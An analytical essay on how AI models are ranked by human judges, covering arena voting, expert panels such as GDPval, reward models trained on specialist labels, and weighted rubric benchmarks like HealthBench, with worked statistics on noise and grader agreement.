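Neither filter checks who is voting. One of LMArena's expert prompts is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that certain games have an equilibrium. A mathematician might write that, but so might a student studying for an exam. The voter may not even have written the prompt, since Arena counts all anonymous votes in its overall ranking and has a separate category for votes by the prompt's author. Arena (2026) nevertheless states on its help pages that the expert ranking uses prompts "created by expert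 contributors". LMArena originally described the labels more carefully, as looser and noisier than those that human experts would give.

The expert filter spreads out the scores, and not just because it leaves fewer votes. Fewer votes mean more random variation, which can make the gaps between models look wider, so LMArena drew 20 random samples of general votes and of votes on hard prompts, each the size of the expert set. The top 30 models spanned 56 points on average in the general samples, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts.

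Discarding 94.5% of prompts also makes the expert ranking less certain. If votes are as common on expert prompts as on others, the expert ranking has about one vote for every 18 in the general one, so its margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide (the square root of 18). Its scores are only 1.5 times as spread out. For a typical pair of top models, the general ranking therefore still shows with more confidence which one its voters prefer. The expert ranking does better only for pairs whose gap grows more than 4.3 times.

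### Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1

Some pairs of models are much further apart on expert prompts than in general. In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, each with more than 1,300 points, after correcting for answer style. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost the same general score but very different expert scores.

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
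|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Opus's lead | −5 | +105 |
| Predicted win rate for Opus | 49% | 65% |
| Direct votes needed to detect the gap | about 18,500 | about 45 |

The last two rows follow from the Bradley-Terry formula. On general prompts, Opus's predicted win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(5/400)) ≈ 0.493

and on expert prompts it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−105/400)) ≈ 0.647

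A simple 95% margin of error equals the distance from an even split when the number of votes is about 0.96 / (P − 0.5)², where P is the win rate. The distance is 0.0072 in the first case, which requires about 18,500 votes, and 0.147 in the second, which requires about 45, a roughly 400-fold reduction. Because only 5.5% of prompts qualify, collecting 45 expert votes on this pair would take about 820 ordinary battles between the two models, still a small fraction of 18,500.

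Arena published these scores without margins of error. A month earlier, the expert scores of some recently added models had margins of 26 to 36 points. Neither Opus 4.5 nor Grok 4.1 was in November's expert top 30, so both were probably new and had few expert votes. If each score had a margin of 30 points, the lead had a margin of about 42, and the true win rate was probably between 59% and 70%. On that assumption, chance alone can't explain the lead, but it may have inflated the figure. Opus 4.5 had the largest gain of all 139 models, and the largest of many uncertain numbers is usually too high. The reasoning version of Opus gained only about 53 points, compared with 85 for the ordinary version. If the ordinary version had also gained 53, it would have led Grok by 73 points and won about 60% of the time.

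Arena calls the change from general to expert score a model's "expert advantage". Opus has +85 and Grok has −25. Only gaps between models are meaningful, so the figure to rely on is the 110 points Opus gained on Grok.

Across all 139 models, reasoning models had a median advantage of +15, and non-reasoning models −9. This fits the idea that expert prompts bring out real differences in ability, since working through a problem should help most when the problem is hard. But there are exceptions, such as Opus, and many of the non-reasoning models are also older.

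### Quality or another taste

A wider spread in arena scores shows only that voters agree more often about which answer they prefer. They might agree because one answer is correct or because it looks better.

People judging websites notice their looks first. Arena says that Code Arena's voters assess whether an application works, how easy it is to use and whether it matches the request, but also "design, taste, and aesthetics". *The Future of Live Coding Evaluations*, a personal blog post, goes further and claims that the votes mostly reflect design taste, but gives no measurement. Looks are a fair thing to judge when someone has asked for a home page, and website design was the largest category in WebDev Arena, at 15% of prompts. They matter less for a booking system that exposes its customers' passwords, a fault that nobody would find by clicking around for a minute. The style correction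 for text wouldn't help, because it doesn't measure how attractive a colour scheme is.

Correcting for style in *RSI Arena*, which had 795 votes, reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten models by more than 40%, from 365 to 208 points. List items and bold text had more influence than length. But the human ratings agreed with the models' progress on standard tests about equally well before and after the correction, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.72.

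Other evidence suggests that votes on code track ability to a fair extent. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated in a draft paper that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% of the gain in coding. These figures depend on a statistical model of how people choose, and on what counts as intelligence in that model.

LMArena compared its ranking for expert prompts with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks judged by human experts. Five models appeared in both in comparable versions, and they ranked in the same order except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 swapped places. Those two were only 4 points apart on the expert leaderboard, with margins of error of 12 and 17 points, so the disagreement may be due to chance. The agreement is encouraging, but five models from different generations would probably rank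 in a similar order on many tests.

An arena also can't control which prompts its users submit. In WebDev Arena, so many people clicked on the sample prompts on the front page that removing duplicates cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, though the ranking hardly changed. LMArena's *How Many User Prompts are New?* found that about 75% of each day's prompts on the general site were unlike any from earlier days. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the questions, but scores from different months may rest on different tasks. Such changes can affect a narrow arena more because each group of users casts a larger share of its votes.

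### Ranking by the voter's profession

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, runs a ranking called Showdown and has information about its voters that Arena lacks. Scale's contributors get free access to leading models through a chat application, which sometimes offers them two answers to compare, though they can decline to vote. Scale takes each person's latest job title from their résumé, and a language model sorts the titles into 12 professions.

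Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 108,176 Showdown battle prompts from May 2024 to November 2025. They found that knowing the voter's profession helped to predict the vote, even after they controlled for the models, the style of the answers and the topic of the prompt.

Their test shows that profession matters but doesn't measure how much. The test statistic was 393, while chance alone would give about 209. If the test covered all the battles, the excess corresponds to a typical shift of about 14 points in the gap between two models, or about 10 after controlling for topic. A 14-point shift changes a win rate by 2 percentage points, but it is twice the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, so it could easily change which model leads. Some models also shift more than others. In 32,535 battles on coding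 tasks, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models in the comparison noticeably higher than people in other jobs did.

Showdown's data are also a reason to be careful with Arena's occupational rankings. Among Scale's users, healthcare workers wrote only 11% of the prompts about health, and legal professionals wrote under 4% of those about law. If Arena's visitors are at all similar, its medical ranking mostly reflects what patients prefer, and its legal ranking mostly reflects what people without legal training prefer. Gu and colleagues rated 61% of medical professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult, and 51% of legal professionals', so filtering by difficulty should raise the share of professionals. But it would also discard many of the ordinary questions they ask at work.

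Engineers may prefer Claude because they notice faults that other people miss, or because Claude is better at the tasks engineers bring. Within technology, engineers more often asked about managing servers and securing systems, while other people more often asked about AI models and spreadsheets. To separate the two explanations, both groups would have to judge the same pairs of answers.

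## Do domain experts judge answers better than the crowd?

In the early days of Arena, Chiang and colleagues tested whether experts judge differently from the crowd by having two experts compare answers that visitors had already voted on. They took 160 votes on GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and 160 on GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and hid the models' names from the experts. The experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine.

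| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with the crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with the experts | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to visitors who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The Llama column fits this explanation. In the other column, expert 2 agreed with the crowd more often than with expert 1, though with 160 battles a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

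"Decent" may be too generous, because voters often agree by chance when one model is much stronger. If the crowd and expert 1 had voted at random, but still picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama 81% and 89% of the time respectively, they would have agreed on about 75% of battles, slightly more than their actual 72.8%. By the same calculation, the two experts would have agreed on 79%, well below their actual 89.8%. The chance figures are approximate because some votes were ties.

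Random mistakes by careless voters pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models without changing which one leads. The win rate against Llama corresponds to a lead of about 255 rating points in the crowd's votes and about 350 in the experts'. More careful judges would therefore restore some of the ranking's room to separate models.

This check measured care more than expertise. The students weren't specialists in the prompts' subjects, and a visitor who spent five minutes with a search engine might have done as well. The models are also long out of date, and mistakes in a current model's answers are probably harder to find.

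### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept Arena's method but recruited researchers to vote. A researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, for example what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise for use in therapies. A search system finds 30 relevant passages, and two models each write a long answer citing them. The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. By January 2026 the site had 20,832 votes on 47 models.

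A second expert with a closely related background judged 400 of the pairs. The two experts agreed 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When people judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

The best sign that these voters look at substance is how they treat citations. Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each citation supported the answer, then estimated how citations affected the votes. They compared the results with those from Search Arena, a public arena for models that search the web. A positive number means voters reward the feature.

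| Feature of the answer | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the answer | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations (in SciArena, also contradicting ones) | −0.154 | 0.27 |
| Greater length | 0.141 | 0.33 |

Visitors to Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while the researchers who voted on SciArena penalised irrelevant citations. The two sites had different questions and models, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable, but it is harder for those differences to explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

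Length mattered less to the researchers too. The site's design may be part of the reason, because SciArena tells models to write plain text and uses another model to remove leftover formatting. General Arena voters, with a length coefficient of 0.25, fell between the two groups. If all the studies measured length on the same scale, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 53.5% of the time on SciArena and 56% of the time on Arena.

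On SciArena, researchers picked a winner in 89% of votes and rejected both answers in 2.8%. That rejection rate is less than a third of the one Gostev found among top models on the general site, so experts don't always find more fault than visitors. But SciArena's models had an advantage because the search system had already found the sources.

Expertise is also narrow. Three SciArena researchers reviewed 150 later votes from the wider scientific community but didn't know the subject well enough to judge 17 of them. They called 74% of the remaining 133 votes clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They knew how each person had voted, which may have made them lenient.

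SciArena's top ten models spanned 110 points, about four times the range on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Some of that spread is noise, since a model with 200 battles has a margin of error of about 50 points. No lay visitors voted on the same pairs, so SciArena can't show how far the crowd would have disagreed with the experts.

### How GDPval's panel works

The organiser of an expert panel chooses and pays its judges, whereas an arena takes whichever voters turn up. *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is one of the most elaborate examples of a panel (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, within each, the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. The resulting 44 occupations include nurses, lawyers, software developers and concierges.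 The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the published results come from a subset of 220.

The experts needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility, then required a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants went on to write tasks for the full set. Patwardhan and colleagues say they paid the experts well but give no rate.

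Each task comes from real work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking guest accommodation. An expert writes the request and supplies a finished version, which becomes the human baseline. At least three people review every task before OpenAI accepts it. The median task in the subset takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

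Other professionals from the same occupation then receive the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled work products. They rank the work products and explain their choice in writing. For each task, OpenAI collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each attempt.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Its own models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a model's work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

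Graders took an average of 109 minutes to judge a task the first time they saw it. Berkeley's students needed three to five minutes per pair, and the median programmer in Copilot Arena voted after 7 seconds. Patwardhan and colleagues value one such 109-minute review at $86, based on median US wages. The study called for 1,980 gradings per model, which would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000 at those rates. Graders are probably faster when they return to a task, but people this experienced cost more than the median wage.

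That makes small gaps very expensive for a panel to detect, whereas open crowd voting gets its judgements from visitors for free. By the vote counts given earlier, a panel comparing two models directly would need about 190 judgements to detect a 50-point lead, costing $16,000. A 10-point lead would need about 4,600 judgements, costing nearly $400,000.

Checking the models' work also reduces the time they save. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than a professional, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that someone who tried GPT-5 first, reviewed the result and redid the work whenever it fell short would finish only 1.12 times faster.

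A panel can choose between work products or score each one separately. Choosing is easier to explain to graders, and the human baseline gives the result a meaning that a contest between two models lacks. But a loss to a professional may be a near miss or a disaster. To find out which, OpenAI asked other experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost:

- about 3% of the ratings called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong;
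- about 26% called it bad and unfit for use;
- roughly half called it acceptable, though weaker than the human version;
- 23% disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

A large share of GPT-5's losses were usable work, which the win rate alone doesn't show. Other panels write their criteria in advance, as physicians did for OpenAI's HealthBench.

### Is GDPval running out of headroom?

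In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, gave about 74% for the best model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists higher figures again:

| Model | Wins or ties against the human expert |
|---|---|
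| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These figures include ties as wins for the model, so a model exactly as good as the professional would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. A rate of 85% is still far above parity.

GDPval still separates Gemini 3.1 Pro from the other five models, but it does little to rank those five. With 220 tasks and nine gradings of each, the margin of error on a score of 85% would be between 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points, depending on how similar the gradings of each task are, so GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. OpenAI sells its Pro versions as stronger models, yet both scored below the ordinary ones, which also suggests that the differences among the five are mostly noise.

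Patwardhan and colleagues expected this and proposed replacing the human baseline with stronger and stronger models. That would make it possible to keep ranking models as they improve, but a win would no longer mean that a model had beaten a professional. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the tasks into its own benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, and found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual formula, Sol would win 56% of their contests. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45.

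OpenAI reported dozens of results in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, but did not include a GDPval score or explain its absence.

Harder tasks would also give the benchmark more headroom. In the 2025 results, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as the work got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Real requests are often that vague. Models that score high on GDPval can therefore still improve a lot at professional work, including anything that involves talking to colleagues, which the benchmark excludes.

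### What disagreement between experts means for training

Pairs of GDPval graders averaged 70.8% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues counted matching choices as full agreement, opposite choices as none, and a tie from one grader with a preference from the other as half. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

Agreement between experts limits how accurate a reward model trained on such labels can be, but the limit depends on where they disagree. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 pairs without ties, and experts agree equally often in both.

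| | Mild doubt about every pair | Clear pairs and toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| How experts divide | 82.2% to 17.8% on every pair | Unanimous on 42 pairs, evenly split on 58 |
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| Best possible match with one expert's labels | 82% | 71% |

In the left-hand column, two experts agree with probability

0.822² + 0.178² ≈ 0.71

A perfect reward model would always choose the answer that most experts prefer. It would match a single expert 82% of the time, more often than another expert does, because it would make no slips. In the right-hand column, it would match all 42 unanimous labels and half of the other 58, for a total of 71. More training could not raise either figure, so a developer who tested only against single labels couldn't show that a model was better than this.

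The distinction changes how good GDPval's automated grader looks. The grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues compare with 70.8% agreement between two experts. The grader is about 5 points short of perfect if the experts' disagreement resembles the right-hand column, and about 17 points short if it resembles the left-hand one. It was also less reliable on the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because language models tend to favour their own writing. In SciArena, o3 was the best of the language models that Zhao and colleagues tried as judges, matching the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, against 82% for a second researcher.

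Extra labels help when experts have mild doubt about every pair. A majority of three experts then picks the generally preferred answer 92% of the time, so having three experts label each pair gives much cleaner training data. When experts are evenly split on a pair, neither answer is generally preferred, and more labels would only confirm that the reward model should score the two equally.

In SciArena, two experts agreed with each other 82% of the time, while experts repeated their own earlier choices 94% of the time. If experts disagreed only because of careless mistakes, these rates would be about the same, so most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between people. Some experts may have remembered their first answers, which would exaggerate the gap.

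Disagreement among experts also limits win rates. If they had mild doubt about every pair, a model whose work was better than the professional's on every task would still win only 82% of gradings. GPT-5.5 already scores slightly higher, at 84.9% with ties included. Experts presumably disagree less as the difference in quality grows, so scores can rise further, but the remaining 15 points are unlikely to all be cases where the model's work was worse.

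### Models trained on specialists' choices

To test expert labels cleanly, researchers would have specialists and lay people judge the same pairs of answers, train one reward model on each set of labels, and have a separate panel decide which gave better results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, partly meets this standard. It contains about 40,000 comparisons in four groups, each with different requirements for annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for STEM questions (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), work experience in software for code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual group.

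Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to one another and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. They report very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they measured it after this filtering, which removes mistakes but also questions on which specialists genuinely disagree.

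They then trained reward models on each group separately and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In RM-Bench's easy pairs, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer is.

| Training labels | Comparisons | RM-Bench | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
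| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |

The model trained on STEM labels did about as well as the one trained on general labels, with roughly a quarter of the data, which suggests that expertise helps. The model trained on code labels did worst on RM-Bench. It was barely better than chance on hard pairs, and it was poor even at judging code. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions were the cause, because they had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness.

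None of this evidence isolates the effect of expertise, because the groups also differed in their prompts, size and instructions, and a different company supplied the multilingual annotators. The general annotators were paid and screened, so they don't represent an open crowd of voters. The best result on RM-Bench came from people chosen for their languages, most likely because their labels favoured longer answers less.

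Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested it on ArenaHard, which a language model grades. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on the general, STEM and code labels together, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which had scored higher on RM-Bench. The grading model may have given longer answers higher scores, or the difference may come from the prompts, since each run trained on its own set. No specialist checked whether the chatbot's answers had improved, so the experiment can't show how much more training could achieve with expert labels.

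### Polish, and the people a panel leaves out

Experts respond to presentation too. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in GDPval's original results mainly for its layout and visual design. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but lost mostly on formatting. When OpenAI added a prompt that made GPT-5 check the appearance of its files, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

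Some of that is fair judgement, because presentation is part of the job in a finished document, whereas bold headings in a chat answer often add nothing. Before the new prompt, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which no professional could send to a client. But a pairwise choice still combines presentation and correctness in one verdict, and a grader who spends 109 minutes on a task can still favour the better-looking spreadsheet over the correct one. The written explanations help because OpenAI could use them to sort losses into formatting, accuracy and instruction-following.

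A panel also reflects the views of its profession, and GDPval's panels reflect a successful part of it, since OpenAI selected people with records of promotion and former employers such as Goldman Sachs and Boeing. This matters little when colleagues will use the work, so concierges are the right judges of a manual for concierges. It matters more for a chatbot, because Scale's data suggest that most people who ask about law aren't lawyers. A lawyer can tell whether an answer about an eviction notice is correct, which the tenant usually can't, but the tenant knows better whether the answer was clear enough to act on before the deadline. GDPval's graders didn't have to consult anyone in the tenant's position.

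## How are expert rubrics written and graded, and how reliable are the scores?

A panel like GDPval's pays experts for every judgement, and one GDPval review costs about $86. With a rubric, experts write the criteria once, and a language model, the verifier, checks each new answer against them. This moves most of the cost from grading to writing. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, but its chosen verifier makes roughly 3,500 yes-or-no decisions for $0.70.

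### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, set the pattern for many later rubric benchmarks. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It has 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault.

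An imaginary rubric in this format could be used to grade a chatbot's answer to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The answer warns of bleeding and lists the danger signs, but also tells the user how much ibuprofen to take.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | +5 | Yes |
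| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist first | +3 | No |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +2 | Yes |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen to take | −4 | Yes |

The verifier takes the criteria one at a time and answers yes or no to each. For a negative criterion, "yes" means that the answer commits the fault. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, adopt HealthBench's scoring rule and state it as

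score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

The answer about ibuprofen therefore scores (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10.

Akyürek and colleagues use a second rule, which gives credit for avoiding faults, when they compare models on one category of criteria, such as risk disclosure. It adds the total possible penalties to both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the same answer scores (3 + 4) / (10 + 4) = 7/14. Rewording the fault as a merit, "does not give a dose of ibuprofen", with a weight of +4, would have the same effect.

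| Answer | Penalties subtracted | Credit for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria and commits the fault | 3/10 = 30% | 7/14 = 50% |
| Meets the first and third criteria without the fault | 7/10 = 70% | 11/14 = 79% |
| Cost of the fault | 40 percentage points | 29 percentage points |
| Meets no criterion and commits no fault | 0% | 4/14 = 29% |

The two rules differ more in the last row, where a chatbot that only says it is sorry to hear about the user's back gets 29% under the second rule. Both rules rank the answers to any one prompt in the same order, but they can rank models differently across many prompts, because the second rule shrinks score differences most on rubrics with heavy penalties.

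Under HealthBench's rule, a single answer can score below zero. An answer that only gave the dose would score −40% and lower the model's average, but the final average can't go below zero.

Under both rules, no single fault is enough to fail an answer. The answer in the example could seriously harm the user, but the warning about bleeding earns more than the 4 points deducted for the dose. Whoever sets the weights decides how much help offsets a given harm, and a pharmacist might think that nothing could make up for the dose.

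### Who writes the criteria

Four later benchmarks use the same basic method in other fields, but they mean different things by "expert".

| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Tasks | Criteria per task | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 182 lawyers and finance professionals | 1,100 | about 18 | −10 to +10 |
| ProfBench | 38 people in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | 80 | about 31 | 1 to 4 |
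| ResearchRubrics | people with a strong science or technology background | 101 | about 26 | −5 to +5 |
| XpertBench | practitioners and researchers in seven fields | 1,346 | about 17 | 1 to 10 |

The legal contributors to Scale AI's PRBench all have law degrees, and the finance contributors have a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They write questions based on their own work or their clients' questions. They place each rubric criterion on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then choose its weight. A second expert then reviews and edits the rubric.

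Independent experts who checked the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the listed criteria are justified, but checking only those criteria can't show how many important ones are missing.

PRBench's guidelines say that a criterion should test only one thing, which is hard in practice. In one published rubric, for a question about keeping a bank liquid during a market shock, a single criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps on a list, so an answer that names three scores the same on it as an answer that names none.

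ProfBench, from NVIDIA, labels its fields "Physics PhD" or "Finance MBA", but only 45% of its contributors have a PhD and 18% an MBA. The others have related degrees and work experience. Contributors were not allowed to use language models at any stage, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of their criteria.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "expert" more loosely. The benchmark tests systems that search the web at length and write a report. Its contributors needed a strong science or technology background and skill at designing tasks, but not specialist knowledge of the prompt's subject, though they chose subjects they were familiar with. Three people worked on each rubric, and the project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt.

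*XpertBench* (2026), from ByteDance, recruited people with at least three years of practical experience and required them to pass an exam and a trial task. Each expert supplied a task and a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted the rubric, and experts revised it. Sharma and colleagues avoided machine drafts because reviewers may stay too close to them. Reviewers will also probably find a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one.

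### First scores and how fast they rise

The highest initial scores were 65.9% on ProfBench, just under 68% on ResearchRubrics and 66.2% on XpertBench. On PRBench, they were 51% in finance and 50% in law, falling to 39% and 37% on a harder subset. These scores are the weighted share of rubric criteria met, so 66% does not mean the model completed 66% of the tasks.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. Several of the benchmarks tested both models, so their results show roughly how fast scores were rising. The HealthBench score for o3 comes from a sample of the questions.

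| Benchmark | o3 | GPT-5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 61% | 67.2% | about 6 |
| ProfBench | 61.4% | 65.9% | 4.5 |
| PRBench, hard finance questions | 33.6% | 39.4% | 5.8 |
| PRBench, hard legal questions | 35.2% | 37.7% | 2.5 |

XpertBench covers a later period, in which GPT-5 scored 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, scored 66.2%. Most of these gains are between 1 and 1.5 points a month, though scores on legal questions rose more slowly. ResearchRubrics began with a single round of scores, which can't show a trend. The scores for PRBench, ProfBench and ResearchRubrics date from autumn 2025. If the pace held, the best models would now score 10 to 15 points higher, still well short of full marks, but this estimate extrapolates from two models.

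The first scores are low partly because the benchmarks were designed to be hard. PRBench's harder subset is the half of the questions on which the tested models did worst. ProfBench's contributors looked for tasks that were difficult for the best models of July 2025, and XpertBench asked for tasks that models would usually fail. The scores therefore understate how well models do on ordinary professional work.

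A perfect answer might also score less than 100%. If a verifier wrongly rejects one met criterion in ten, for example, the answer loses about a tenth of its points. Comparing a model's score with human scores on the same test is more informative than comparing it with 100%. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, did this and found that physicians who answered with more deliberation outscored the strongest language model. They also outscored physicians' original online replies, so a model that beats an ordinary online reply hasn't necessarily reached the limit of human skill.

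Rubric scores can differ widely between models, ranging from 38% to 66% across the 14 models on XpertBench. But the top three are within 1.7 points of one another, and that ranking uses only 245 of the benchmark's tasks. On ProfBench, GPT-5's total score typically varied by 1.1 points from run to run, so a lead of that size can be due to chance.

### How often graders agree on one criterion

OpenAI had physicians do the same task as the verifier, which was to read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and mark the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so two physicians grading the same case agreed about 78% of the time.

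Chance accounts for much of this agreement, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and random marking at that rate would produce about 65% agreement.

Researchers therefore often use macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" decisions. Random marking scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. When two graders say "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, where kappa is another common measure that corrects for chance.

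| Test | Two experts | Verifier and expert |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.71 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| PRBench | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ProfBench | about 0.96, converted from kappa | 0.79 |

The second row comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Across the whole dataset, OpenAI's verifier, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but the verifiers tested on this small sample did somewhat worse. On the Japanese version, every candidate verifier was also stricter than the physicians.

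ProfBench shows why matching a second expert can be a low bar. Its human graders agreed almost perfectly, and the verifier fell far short of them. The type of criterion probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's agreement study, which used 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. About 70% of the wordings that Borgohain and Mariathas classified required a value judgement. ProfBench's criteria are usually specific, such as whether a report states that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

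Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, more than twice the 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when nothing was. Better-written conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because these differences in uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explain only 2.4% of the variation in their marks.

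Most of the variation in marks (82%) depends on the combination of answer and criterion. Borderline answers cause some of it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found disagreement over answers that were broadly plausible but left things implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. One physician may accept an implied warning while another wants it stated. Some of the variation may also come from carelessness, which Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure because no physician judged the same case twice.

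In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting unclear criteria without using human labels as a guide made language-model judges agree more with one another, but it did not make them agree more with people. Agreement among several such judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Faults can be easier to grade than merits. In MedRealMM, GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.92 for negative criteria and 0.77 for positive ones. This may be because the listed faults are rare, so "no" is usually the right answer.

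Errors on single criteria matter less when a benchmark averages thousands of criteria, because random errors in both directions mostly cancel out. ProfBench's verifier makes many wrong decisions, but the totals it gave three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the totals from human grading.

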